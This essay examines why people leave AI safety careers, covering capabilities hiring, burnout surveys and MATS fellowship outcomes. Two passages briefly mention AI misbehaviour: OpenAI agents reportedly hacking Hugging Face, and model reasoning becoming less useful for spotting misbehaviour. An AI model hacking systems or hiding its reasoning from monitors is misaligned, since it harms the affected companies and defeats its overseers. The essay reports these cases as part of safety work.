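Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI companies can train agents, beginning with software development, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. This is capabilities work, since its purpose is to make AI systems able to do more. But a count like Clay's, which is limited to frontier AI companies, would miss anyone who went to work at Mechanize.

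The three founders were established researchers, not recent fellows, so their departure isn't evidence of how often fellowships lead to this kind of work. It does show how easily the expertise transfers. On its page about working there, Mechanize asks for people with an intuition for what models can and can't do, who can foresee how a model will interpret a task and where it will take shortcuts. Fellows who design safety tests practise the same skills.

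Mechanize had around 35 staff when it wrote that page, so it is small compared with the frontier companies. Hiring five alumni of safety fellowships would hardly change any programme's retention rate. The effect on existential risk would depend on how much those five people sped up automation, which a headcount doesn't measure.

### Would it matter if half went into capabilities?

In the same discussion of MATS, a commenter argued that a programme could do good even if many of its alumni went into capabilities work, because safety researchers are so much scarcer. The commenter's hypothetical example starts with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10:1. A programme that adds 500 people to each group lowers the ratio to 7:1. The commenter thought that a 50% share going into capabilities was very pessimistic.

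There is a simple model in which the ratio is exactly the right thing to look at. Let *C* be the number of capabilities researchers and *S* the number of safety researchers, and suppose that dangerous AI arrives once the first group has done *K* researcher-years of work. This takes *K* ÷ *C* years, so:

safety work done in time = *S* × *K* ÷ *C*

If *K* is 100,000, the original 10,000 capabilities researchers need ten years, and the 1,000 safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work before the deadline. With 500 more people on each side, the deadline comes about six months sooner, but the safety researchers do roughly 14,300 researcher-years of work. On this model, the programme has clearly helped.

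But the model assumes that more people can always make up for less time, which isn't true of some safety work. A government may need several years to pass a law and build an agency to enforce it, and some experiments can't start until others have finished. Extra researchers do little to speed these up, so the lost six months still set this work back. Anyone who thinks time is the scarcest resource should care about the speed of capabilities progress itself, whatever happens to the ratio.

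The argument would also justify a programme with 90% of its alumni building more powerful models. If the ratio starts at 10 to 1, a programme improves it as long as it sends fewer than ten people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety. The person from MATS who gave the 8 to 1 figure thought the break-even point was probably closer to 100 to 1, though 10 to 1 wasn't crazy. Few funders would knowingly pay for a programme with either record, which suggests they don't believe the ratio is all that matters.

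The other assumption is that none of the recruits would have done this work without the programme. The table changes only that assumption and keeps the commenter's numbers.

| Without the programme | Ratio without it | Ratio with it |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 1,000 recruits work in AI | 10:1 | 7:1 |
| Only the 500 capabilities recruits work in AI, on capabilities | 10.5:1 | 7:1 |
| Only the 500 safety recruits work in AI, on safety | 6.7:1 | 7:1 |
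| All 1,000 do the same work as they do now | 7:1 | 7:1 |
| All 1,000 work on safety | 5:1 | 7:1 |

The programme helps in the first two rows, has no effect in the fourth, and makes the ratio worse in the third and fifth. The first row, which is the commenter's case, is probably the least realistic. Many fellows were already heading for safety research when they applied, and good machine-learning engineers can get capabilities jobs without a fellowship. Both facts suggest that the fourth row, where the programme makes little difference, is more realistic.

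The commenter added that capabilities researchers who know something about safety might change course sooner if new evidence of danger appears. They might also use what they learned to build stronger models, though the commenter guessed that the benefits outweighed this risk. That may be so, but nobody seems to have tracked how many such people moved back.

Another participant objected that making today's models behave reliably also makes them more useful, which could speed up capabilities without showing anyone how to control a system much more intelligent than people. If so, some of the 500 people counted on the safety side of the calculation should be counted partly on the other side. The objection applies most strongly to safety researchers whose employers sell the models.

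### Whether a company safety job counts as staying

The case for counting safety researchers at frontier AI companies as having stayed in the field is strongest when they do work that outsiders could hardly do. Carlsmith, for example, had to be at Anthropic to help decide how Claude would behave, though he could write about how an AI model should behave from anywhere.

Tomek Korbak's work at OpenAI is an even clearer example. He tried to find out why the written reasoning of its newest models had become less useful for spotting misbehaviour. He was also the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, when it investigated how hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR was able to investigate partly because someone at OpenAI helped.

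In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, asked people who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that motivated reasoning had for years led him to believe whatever let him continue the research he loved. He thinks safety work at the companies isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race. He also rejects the companies' main excuses, that China or a less responsible American rival would otherwise get there first, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate in time.

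Bengio conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that insiders have. He also founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and told readers that it needs people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His interest in recruiting is a reason for some caution, but it also makes his appeal more practical, because he is offering some of these people another place to work.

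Benton had already made such a move, from Anthropic to METR, when he wrote *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He believes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that the public won't support slowing down while it can't see what the companies are doing. But he sympathizes with the people who remain. He writes that many of them feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

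Fear of the technology doesn't by itself determine whether a researcher leaves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and used to manage Benton, has stayed. After Coxon resigned with a warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives, Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had resigned with similar warnings, but this time important staff who remained endorsed them.

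Coxon had a less flattering explanation for why people stay. He described an atmosphere of resignation, in which they accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. Unvested shares must make this view easier to accept. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) makes a related complaint about the whole movement, which has supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its people. If Williams is right, a fellow who asks around about a company job will mostly hear from people with friends or money in the industry.

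The case for staying also depends on whether the company lets its safety staff speak. OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni in autumn 2026, and the three then wrote to the bodies that oversee safety there. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they defended safety work inside the company because the people doing it "see risks before anyone else". But they warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. This is their side of a disputed story. If they are right about the effect, the remaining safety staff have lost part of their reason to stay.

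People who leave can speak more freely. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and then argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Coxon's resignation had a much larger effect. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. But Coxon drew that attention because he had worked at Anthropic, and resignations are unlikely to keep having the same effect after dozens of them.

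The worry that less conscientious people will replace those who leave is more convincing when many researchers leave at once than when one does. Many qualified people want safety jobs at these companies, so if one researcher leaves, someone nearly as good and probably just as worried can take over. If most of a safety team left at once, the company might struggle to find such people, or might not try. Bengio addresses his appeal to everyone, so he needs an answer to the worry about a mass departure. His best answer is that a company without a credible safety team would find it harder to recruit, sell its models and reassure governments. That might happen, but relying on it would be a big risk.

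For one person deciding alone, seniority probably matters more. An experienced researcher who moves to METR or LawZero can supervise juniors there, which is what outside organisations lack most, and the company can probably fill the vacancy. A fellow in the first year of a company job has much less to offer an outside organisation and may not find a post at one. If that fellow follows Bengio's advice and ends up writing ordinary software, the field loses a safety researcher, while the company only has to hire a replacement.

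## Burnout, isolation and private life

Apart from those who lose grants or get better offers, some people leave because the work exhausts them, because staying would mean living far from their family, or because they no longer want to do it. Few people publicly explain why they left, so it is hard to count how many leave for these personal reasons.

### Greenberg's survey

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes popular in effective altruism. He described the results to Rodriguez (2026) in an interview for 80,000 Hours. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people gave up partway through. Rodriguez puts the total at about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten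 years.

Greenberg asked which of a list of psychological difficulties they faced in their work. The median respondent ticked six.

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
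| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

Fifty-two percent thought these difficulties at least moderately hurt their productivity, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression. The 59% figure for burnout probably covers people in very different states, since Greenberg notes that "burnout" can mean anything from low motivation to feeling too stressed to function.

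Even if the 80 people were a random sample, the 45% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Self-selection could cause a much larger error. The true share would be 29% if people who had considered cutting back or leaving were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, and 62% if they were half as likely, perhaps because exhausted people ignore surveys. A survey about psychological difficulties probably attracts people who have them, so the true share is more likely to be below 45% than above. But the survey leaves out anyone who had already quit, and some of them may have had the worst burnout.

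The 45% figure also doesn't measure how many people leave. Everyone it counts was still doing the work when they answered, and the question combined leaving with cutting back, which might mean taking one day off a week. Someone who had drafted a resignation letter counts the same as someone who considered leaving during one bad week. Greenberg could learn much more by contacting the same people a year later to see who had left.

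Some respondents reported that their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the problem, and a couple complained that the survey had no option for saying the work had improved their mental health. These people might well feel worse if they left the field.

### Burnout at the Generator residency

In an account from the summer of 2026, a university organiser who took part in the Generator Residency described a fellow resident's departure from the field. The residency is a programme at Constellation, an office in the San Francisco Bay Area where people from many AI safety organisations work. The fellow resident arrived with good contacts in the field and was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in it, but burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career, and gave up some of the safety work they had already been doing.

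The organiser didn't think workload alone explained this. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and the Bay Area made it harder. Colleagues talked about AI safety over lunch, housemates worked on AI, and people at evening events talked about much the same things.

A senior programme manager suggested to the organiser that the moral stakes also contribute to burnout. People who believe their work might help prevent human extinction always have a reason to keep going, so they can burn out without working especially long hours. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". Starting young may make this worse, because many people enter the field before they know what pace they can keep up or how much of their identity they want to stake on a career.

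Several residents also ran into poor management. The senior people they worked with didn't always set clear expectations, and sometimes forgot about tasks that weren't urgent. The organiser suspects that a field where everything seems to be an emergency rewards people who are good in a crisis and undervalues follow-through. Poor management deserves more attention than it gets, because it is common and employers can do something about it. Chemistry World's *Supervisors can make or break wellbeing of early-career researchers, survey finds* covers a survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 76% of whom thought their supervisor had affected their wellbeing at least moderately. AI safety is short of experienced supervisors, so bad supervision is probably at least as common there as in other fields.

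The organiser also lists more mundane reasons, such as a move that doesn't suit a partner or old friendships that become harder to maintain. The organiser is not confident that any of these problems is widespread. Generator and Constellation are unusually intense places, and other high-pressure fields may be similar. The organiser is now mentoring a project to interview safety workers and, where possible, the people close to them, and expects to reconsider if most relationships seem fine in the first ten interviews.

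### Distance, visas and families

People far from the main centres can have the opposite problem. In 2024 an AI safety community builder in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 people there for about an hour each, then wrote a survey based on the barriers they described. Of the 37 people who filled it in, 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to.

Of the 36 people who answered a question about loneliness, 26 (72%) had felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing an AI safety career, including 14 who felt this way often or always. In addition, 83% at least sometimes had negative emotions such as self-doubt or fear of failure. The loneliness figure is more than twice Greenberg's 32%, but the questions were different, and someone who is sometimes lonely might not tick loneliness on a list of difficulties.

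The survey's respondents also rated how much each barrier had held them back, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). A lack of well-paid local jobs scored highest (3.11), followed by a lack of mentorship (3.03). The 13 people in governance had more trouble with jobs (3.46) and money (2.92) than the 21 in technical work (2.81 and 1.90), who were held back most by a lack of mentorship (3.30). Since most respondents had not yet found a post, these scores are better evidence about getting into the field than about leaving it. They suggest what a fellow returning to Sydney from a programme in London might face.

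Local prospects may have improved. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that Australia is setting up an AI Safety Institute and that many of the 139 professionals polled about it were excited, although some worried that bureaucracy would put off the best candidates. But one institute can employ only a limited number of people, and someone in Perth or Auckland might still have to move.

The loneliness in Australia and the burnout in California are compatible, since someone can have too few colleagues who understand the work or too few friends who talk about anything else. Vox, the magazine of Radboud University in the Netherlands, reports that academics with strong social networks have fewer mental health problems, though people who feel well may also find it easier to keep friends. Many of Greenberg's respondents advised newcomers to keep up relationships outside the field.

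Moving to a centre isn't always possible. A work visa usually depends on an employer, so a foreign fellow whose programme ends may have to leave the country just when they need to be near possible employers. An independent research grant may cover their living costs without giving them the right to stay. There is little direct evidence of how often visa problems end careers in AI safety. *From Promise to Precarity*, a blog post about international postdocs, lists visa hurdles among the reasons researchers leave academia or move to other countries, but it is an opinion piece and doesn't measure the effect.

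Partners and children also limit where people can work. Nature's *Postdocs in their thirties tire of putting life on hold* reports on a 2023 survey of 3,838 postdocs, 61% of whom worked outside their home country. Those aged 31 to 40 were less satisfied with their job security and work–life balance than those under 30. Career dissatisfaction was also higher among people on their third or fourth postdoc (34%) than among those on their first (24%). One couple, both 35, rented a flat in Hamburg while one worked remotely for a university five hours away by train. They had agreed to settle wherever either first found a permanent job, and would not move again for a temporary one.

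Many AI safety fellows are still in their twenties and can move from place to place for a few years. As they get older, more of them will probably turn down another three-month programme in Berkeley, even if they are just as interested in the subject.

### What leavers say about leaving

Richard Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher before leaving the field, and explained why in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, had funded him for nine months at about $5,000 a month. Two funds then rejected his applications for more money. He knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him remotely, and for family reasons he didn't want to move.

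Möhn thought he could have gone back to part-time work, filled the gaps in his knowledge and tried again. "But I don't feel like it," he wrote. He had spent four years doing what he thought he should do and now wanted to do something fun. He could tell whether software he wrote worked, but he always doubted whether his research was useful.

A survey that allowed only one answer might record Möhn's reason for leaving as either lost interest or lost funding. When a reader asked what would have made a difference, he replied that he would probably have continued if he'd had more money, especially with a collaborator whose strengths complemented his own. He also wished he'd had a patient mentor in 2016 who told him to study for a year or two before trying to produce research. His loss of interest seems to have resulted partly from these other problems, which better support might have prevented.

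One of the people who replied to Möhn had also given up, around 2004 or 2005, after deciding they weren't cut out for alignment research. They later dropped out of a doctorate because they had lost the spirit to finish it, their wife was ill and they needed a job that paid more. Working as a software engineer gave them money and confidence, and in 2017 they began doing alignment research again, unpaid and in their spare time. They don't count as having returned to the field, since they still spend their working week on another job.

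People can also leave a post for family reasons and stay in the field. In *Reflections on AISI*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute announces a move back to the Bay Area for family reasons and plans to start a non-profit for alignment research there. The Bay Area has a lot of AI safety work, whereas Möhn's family commitments kept him in a city with almost none.

These three people chose to write about their decisions, and people who leave angry or ashamed may be less likely to do so. The accounts can show how reasons combine, but not how common each reason is.

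### When commitment fades

Some people stop caring as much. In 2018 Joey Savoie, an early member of the effective altruism movement, looked at what had become of 38 people he had met about five years earlier, during his first year in the movement. He included only people who had identified with it for at least six months and had acted on this, such as by running a group or pledging to donate. He sorted them into a very committed group (labelled "50%") and a less committed one ("10%"). The labels roughly reflected how important the movement was in their lives, not only how much they gave.

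| Commitment at the start | People | Still about as committed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 16 | 9 (56%) |
| About 10% | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| Both groups | 38 | 17 (45%) |

Savoie wrote that about 30% of the first group and 60% of the second had drifted away, but his counts give 44% and 64%. With so few people, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. He found no single reason for the drift, though for many it coincided with a life change, such as starting work, moving to another city, marrying or having children.

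In response, someone looked up the 2011 founding team of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, and judged that about 75% were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. Todd (2020), in *Review of 'value drift' estimates, and several new estimates*, warns that such samples include people with very different levels of involvement and that comparing them directly can mislead.

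These figures transfer even less well to trained researchers. Savoie measured commitment to a movement, and a safety researcher can lose all interest in effective altruism and stay in the same job. Conversely, someone who still cares deeply about existential risk may work in a bank because nobody in the field would hire them. The pay, colleagues and skills that come with a research job also give people reasons to stay when their enthusiasm fades. Savoie's 55% is therefore probably too high an estimate for fellows who find stable work, but it could be about right for those who don't.

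A mother who replied to Savoie described a problem that his count could easily miss. After she had a baby, other people in the movement kept assuming she no longer cared about having an impact, though nobody asked her child's father whether he wanted to stay at home. People often share opportunities informally, so she wondered how many she had missed. If acquaintances stop telling a new parent about jobs, the parent may do less, and the acquaintances will then think they were right about her commitment.

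### Is the strain special to catastrophic risk?

Work on human extinction might be unusually hard on people, or it might cause the same strain as any insecure, competitive job that requires a lot of thinking. One commenter in an online discussion of Greenberg's survey preferred the second explanation. They thought the first was surely part of the truth, but called it "flattering" because it attributes people's distress to the importance of their work.

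The figures for academic researchers don't suggest that AI safety is exceptional. Nature surveyed more than 7,600 postdocs in the summer of 2020 and found that 51% had considered leaving active research because of work-related mental health concerns. In the later of two surveys of early- and mid-career Australian scientists summarised by Future Campus, 60% had considered leaving. In a 2023 survey of 11,371 academics in Germany, 71% of postdocs on fixed-term contracts were unhappy and would consider resigning, according to Research Professional News' *Majority of junior-level academics are thinking about quitting, survey finds*.

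| Who answered | What they had considered or would consider | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People in high-impact causes, 2026 | Cutting back or leaving because of psychological difficulties | 45% |
| Postdocs, mostly in Europe and North America, 2020 | Leaving research because of work-related mental health | 51% |
| Australian scientists, 2022 | Leaving | 60% |
| German postdocs on fixed-term contracts, 2023 | Resigning from their current post | 71% |

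The questions are too different for a ranking. Nature's respondents also chose whether to take part, and they answered during the pandemic, which six in ten thought had worsened their career prospects. But Greenberg's question produced the lowest share of yes answers, even though it was in one way the easiest to say yes to because it included cutting back.

Someone else in the discussion argued that the comparison supports the first explanation. Academia has bad pay, too many doctorates and little job security, whereas AI safety is fairly well funded. If people in AI safety feel just as bad without those problems, something else must be hurting them, such as constant exposure to the possibility of catastrophe. This argument depends on AI safety jobs being secure, and Kelly-Bene replied that many of them aren't, since much of the field relies on fellowships and short grants.

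The German survey offers some evidence that job insecurity matters. Only one in five professors was dissatisfied, although professors and postdocs work on the same subjects in the same institutions. But job security can't explain the whole gap, because professors are also older and better paid, and most of the unhappiest postdocs never become professors.

Dreisörner, Goetz and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers*, pooled the existing studies. Their preprint, *Prevalence and Severity of Psychological Distress Among Early-Career Researchers*, drew on 139 studies and nearly 129,000 people. According to Optics & Photonics News' *A Mental Health Crisis in Academia*, raised anxiety was three to five times as common among these researchers as among other people their age, and did not differ significantly between disciplines. If anxiety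 is this common in ordinary disciplines, AI safety needs no special explanation for having many anxious people. The finding can't rule out an extra burden in AI safety, though, because most academic disciplines don't involve thinking about extinction every day.

Greenberg's own list is slight evidence for ordinary causes. Fear of death and hopelessness, the difficulties most closely tied to catastrophe, were among the least common, while impostor syndrome and burnout are familiar in any competitive profession. Guilt and trouble switching off could come from either source. Greenberg also noted that earlier generations lived with the threat of Nazi conquest and nuclear war, so the dread is not new. Most of those people, however, did not need to seek funding to work on the threats they faced.

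Better evidence would separate the effect of the work's subject on burnout from the effect of job security. The burnout rates in this table are invented to show what each explanation predicts.

| Group | If insecurity causes the strain | If the subject causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers on short contracts | 60% | 60% |
| Safety researchers in permanent jobs | 30% | 60% |
| Other researchers on short contracts | 60% | 30% |
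| Other researchers in permanent jobs | 30% | 30% |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the explanations. Greenberg's published figures don't separate people with permanent jobs from people on short grants, so comparing his respondents with postdocs can't settle the dispute. A future survey could ask how many months remain on each person's contract. The most useful comparison group would be engineers working on ordinary products at the same AI companies as safety researchers, since their pay, hours and offices are similar.

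The results could still mislead if anxious people are more likely to choose safety work. Greenberg describes himself as a lifelong worrier, and a field devoted to catastrophe may attract people like him. To check for this, a fellowship would have to ask all its applicants, including those it rejects, about anxiety and burnout when they apply and again a year later. If both groups were equally anxious at the start, but the accepted applicants became much more anxious even when they had secure jobs, this would be good evidence that the work itself is harmful.

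## The MATS extension: more months of research after the fellowship

A programme can pay for more research time, though it can't do much about a fellow's visa or family ties. The MATS extension is the best-documented example of this support. MATS published a detailed retrospective on the extension that ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024, and asked participants some months later what they were doing.

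Almost all of them had wanted to continue because the main programme's ten weeks had only been enough to get their research started. They also had practical reasons. MATS found that by the end of the main programme, funding had become a bigger obstacle to the cohort's careers than at the start, and over 60% still saw their publication record as an obstacle. Four more months could help them publish, but in 2024 the fellows had to find their own funding for the extension.

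### Getting in

When choosing fellows for the extension, MATS considered their mentor's endorsement, a grant from an outside funder, and a research plan. The grants usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Fellows wrote their plans halfway through the main programme, explaining which risk from AI they wanted to reduce and how their project would help. MATS alumni graded the plans, and many fellows reused parts of them in their grant applications.

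MATS treated an outside grant as an independent assessment of a fellow's research. This was sensible, but it meant the extension mostly supported people who had already secured money to live on. A fellow whose grant application failed could also lose their mentor, office and research manager.

Of the 63 fellows in the cohort, 50 applied for the extension and 36 got in, which is 72% of applicants and 57% of the cohort. Mentors don't seem to have screened out many fellows. When MATS asked them how strongly they believed each fellow should receive support to continue, their average rating was 8.1 out of 10.

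About 45% of the 36 worked from a shared office in London, 11% from one in Berkeley, and the rest remotely. Visas partly explain this, because a foreign fellow could get permission to do independent research in London for up to six months, while the United States typically limited such visits to three months. Remote fellows mostly cited visas or personal reasons, and some who already lived in the United States preferred not to be in Berkeley.

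### What the research managers did

Mentors met their fellows less often during the extension, so research managers took over part of their role. MATS had developed the research manager's job during the previous extension, in autumn 2023. Until then, its staff had offered optional sessions on planning and productivity. A coordinator in London and Ethan Perez, one of the mentors, instead tried a compulsory weekly check-in for each of Perez's fellows. The coordinator asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power the fellow needed and whether they had any feedback for Perez. The coordinator then sent Perez a report. Perez said these reports were almost as useful to him as his own one-to-one meetings.

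By spring 2024 MATS had two research managers in London, and everyone in the extension could work with one. The managers helped fellows decide what to do next, finish papers before conference deadlines and get more out of their mentors. Fellows also valued the emotional support and having someone who would notice if they got stuck. They found the managers more helpful than during the main programme, largely because they now saw less of their mentors.

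Some fellows needed little of this support. Others, especially junior ones who had never had a manager, didn't know what to ask for. A few felt more isolated than in the main programme. In one case, new fellows were extending the work of an earlier fellow they didn't know, and MATS thought an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

It is hard to measure how much research management added. The closest estimate comes from the main programme, where the median fellow thought it had helped them accomplish 10% more and valued it at $1,000. Both figures are guesses by fellows who did not pay for the service.

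### Papers

All 36 fellows worked full-time and none dropped out. About 75% published their research in some form, such as a paper, a blog post or a codebase.

MATS also reports that 57% had a paper accepted at a conference or after peer review, but it describes this in one place as a share of those who published something and in another as a share of the whole cohort. The true share of the cohort is therefore about 43% or about 57%. Even 43% is respectable for people who had mostly started their projects that January. The fellows were evenly split between feeling they had fallen short of, met or exceeded their goals.

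### Where 18 of the fellows were in December 2024

MATS followed up 18 of the 36. It describes the follow-up as both three months and about five months after the extension. The data are from early December, a little over four months after the official end, although some fellows may have started and finished late.

Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) were doing none. With so few people, the 95% interval for the 61% is about 39% to 80%.

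| Situation | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| Doctorate | 22% | 4 |
| No job or funding | 17% | 3 |
| Technical safety organisation | 6% | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
| Not in the list | | 3 |

Elsewhere in the same retrospective, MATS writes that about 17% had found work at established organisations, which seems to contradict the 6% in the list. The three missing people may explain the difference. One of them may be the fellow who had co-founded a new safety organisation, Decode Research. If so, and if the other two worked at established organisations that MATS did not class as technical safety organisations, then three people had jobs at established organisations and both figures are right. This is only the simplest explanation. Between one and three of the 18 had probably found a job at an existing safety organisation.

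The unemployment figure, 3 out of 18, has attracted more attention. MATS counted any paid position as employment, including a place on another programme, so these three people had no paid position at all. But the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 39%, so the programme's underlying unemployment rate could be very low or more than a third.

That interval also assumes that the 18 were a random half of the cohort. The true rate could be anywhere from 8%, if all the others had jobs, to 58%, if none did. The error could go either way, because unemployed people may avoid questions about their careers, but they also have more time to answer and more reason to stay in touch with MATS.

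The three may still have been applying for safety jobs, but any reasonable offer is hard to refuse after four months without pay. The six independent researchers were better off, although some probably needed another grant within months.

### Plans and outcomes

Towards the end of the extension, 16 fellows told MATS what they hoped to do next. Almost all wanted to join an existing organisation, and most aimed for a frontier AI company. When MATS compared these plans with what happened, it found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier company and done so, though several had tried. One person had taken a technical job at such a company but not in safety, and at least one who had aimed for a frontier company was unemployed.

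Four people were clear successes. Two had planned to do a doctorate and were doing one, and a third was the co-founder of Decode Research. The fourth had been hired by a safety organisation and thought this "probably only happened because of MATS".

Some of the others may have reached a frontier company later, since four months is a short time in a field where one job application took eight. Prospects may also have improved since. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, a group of mentors from Anthropic writes that its fellows often end up at places like Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. This is an advertisement and gives no numbers, but it is plausible, because hiring managers most trust candidates they have already worked with.

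The fellows were only moderately sure of their plans, with a median of 6.5 out of 10. MATS grouped their doubts by how common they were:

- At least 60% worried about whether they were technically ready, which direction to take, or how few jobs there were. Some had seen leading companies ask for three to five years of engineering experience.
- Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas and the lack of work outside the San Francisco Bay Area, or the instability of grants. A similar share wondered whether research suited them at all.
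- Smaller numbers had trouble finding collaborators, thought about other causes, or wondered whether their best realistic option was to do MATS again.

Most of the 16 had worked in London, so the survey probably understates the problems of people who worked remotely because they couldn't get a visa.

An extension can help with only some of this. Four months of supervised work can produce a paper and a good reference, and can show someone whether they like research. It can't give them three years of engineering experience, a visa or a job opening.

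### What MATS proposed to change

MATS called the three unemployed alumni "a partial failure of our offboarding processes", but also noted that there were fewer safety jobs than people who wanted them. It found that people in the alumni's position often had no backup plan when their first choice failed, struggled to move from a supervised programme into industry, or lacked skills or research experience.

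MATS proposed to identify fellows at risk early by looking for visa constraints, gaps in technical skills and underdeveloped career plans. It would then offer regular career coaching throughout the extension, help each fellow develop a concrete backup plan, and prepare them for job applications. It also considered matching alumni with collaborators and forming peer groups. Some fellows wanted mentoring and coaching to continue after the extension, but MATS wasn't sure this would be worth the cost.

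Early identification looks like the best of these ideas. A research manager who already meets a fellow every week can ask about visas and plans in the first week with almost no extra effort, and a fellow who learns in April that they need a sponsor has time to look for one. Coaching for applications is less promising because, while posts are scarce, it mostly changes who gets them.

Backup plans could reduce unemployment without any new safety jobs, because they point people towards doctorates and ordinary technology companies. But they may also increase the number who leave the field. A fellow who takes a software job as soon as their first choice falls through lowers both the unemployment rate and the retention rate. That may still be right for the fellow, who needs an income, but MATS would have to report both rates to show what the coaching had done.

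### Would they have done as well without it?

It is hard to measure the extension's effect by comparing fellows who got one with fellows who didn't, because selection means the two groups may already have differed. In 2024 the outside grant was the biggest problem, since comparing accepted with rejected fellows partly meant comparing people who had an income with people who didn't.

Newer records have the same problem. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of a May 2026 analysis, counts the fellows in each cohort who had published at least one paper and lists extension fellows separately.

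| Cohort | Main programme only | Main programme and extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| All four | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) |

Extension fellows were ahead in every cohort, and the overall gap is too large to be due to chance, though it could be due to selection.

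A survey of MATS alumni hints that selection isn't the whole explanation. MATS ran it in the third quarter of 2025, when that summer's cohort could have been in the extension for at most a few weeks. Six of the 18 respondents entering the extension reported a publication, compared with 6 of the 15 who weren't. So the fellows MATS picked don't seem to have been ahead at the start. But the numbers are tiny, alumni chose whether to answer, and a mentor may see promise in someone long before they publish.

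Several paid months of research will very likely produce some extra papers, but publication counts can't show whether the extension keeps people in the field.

A better comparison would be a regression discontinuity design like the one suggested for admissions. MATS could rank everyone whose mentor endorsed them by the grade on their research plan, then compare what those just above and just below the acceptance line were doing a year after the extension ended. The comparison works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the correlations between the grades and mentors' ratings of the same fellows were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with whether a fellow later published were between −0.03 and 0.08. Grades so weakly related to these other measures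 are a poor way to choose people, but they make it more believable that fellows just above and just below the line were about equally good.

The main difficulty is that each cohort provides few people to compare. If a cohort has 120 fellows, about 113 apply for the extension, and MATS turns down 20% of them, 23 people are rejected. If half of those were close to the cutoff, each cohort would add about 11 people to the rejected group. MATS would need about 80 people in each group to distinguish reliably between retention rates of 80% and 60%. That would take seven cohorts, or a little over two years at three cohorts a year.

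MATS could answer a narrower question sooner by randomising the length of the extension. When reviewers can't decide whether a fellow should get six months or twelve, they could toss a coin. Nobody would lose their place, and mentors would already have chosen the fellows they wanted. This would measure only the value of the second six months, but that would be useful to know because those months are expensive and MATS has to decide who gets them anyway.

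### The extension in 2026

The extension has changed a lot since the retrospective. MATS's *Program Overview* shows that the next one, in autumn 2024, still lasted about four months. By 2025, it lasted six to twelve months. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows now don't need their own funding, because MATS arranges the stipend, housing and computing.

| | Spring 2024 | 2026 |
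|---|---|---|
| Length | About 4 months | 6 or 12 months |
| Who finds the money | The fellow | MATS |
| Share of applicants accepted | 72% | About 80% |
| Share of all fellows who continue | 57% | About 75% |

In May 2026 MATS advertised that over 80% of fellows receive an extension, but in August it gave this as the share of those who apply. The August version fits the other figures better. If 75% of fellows continue and 80% of applicants get in, about 94% of fellows must be applying, up from 79% in 2024. One reason is probably that fellows don't have to find a grant first.

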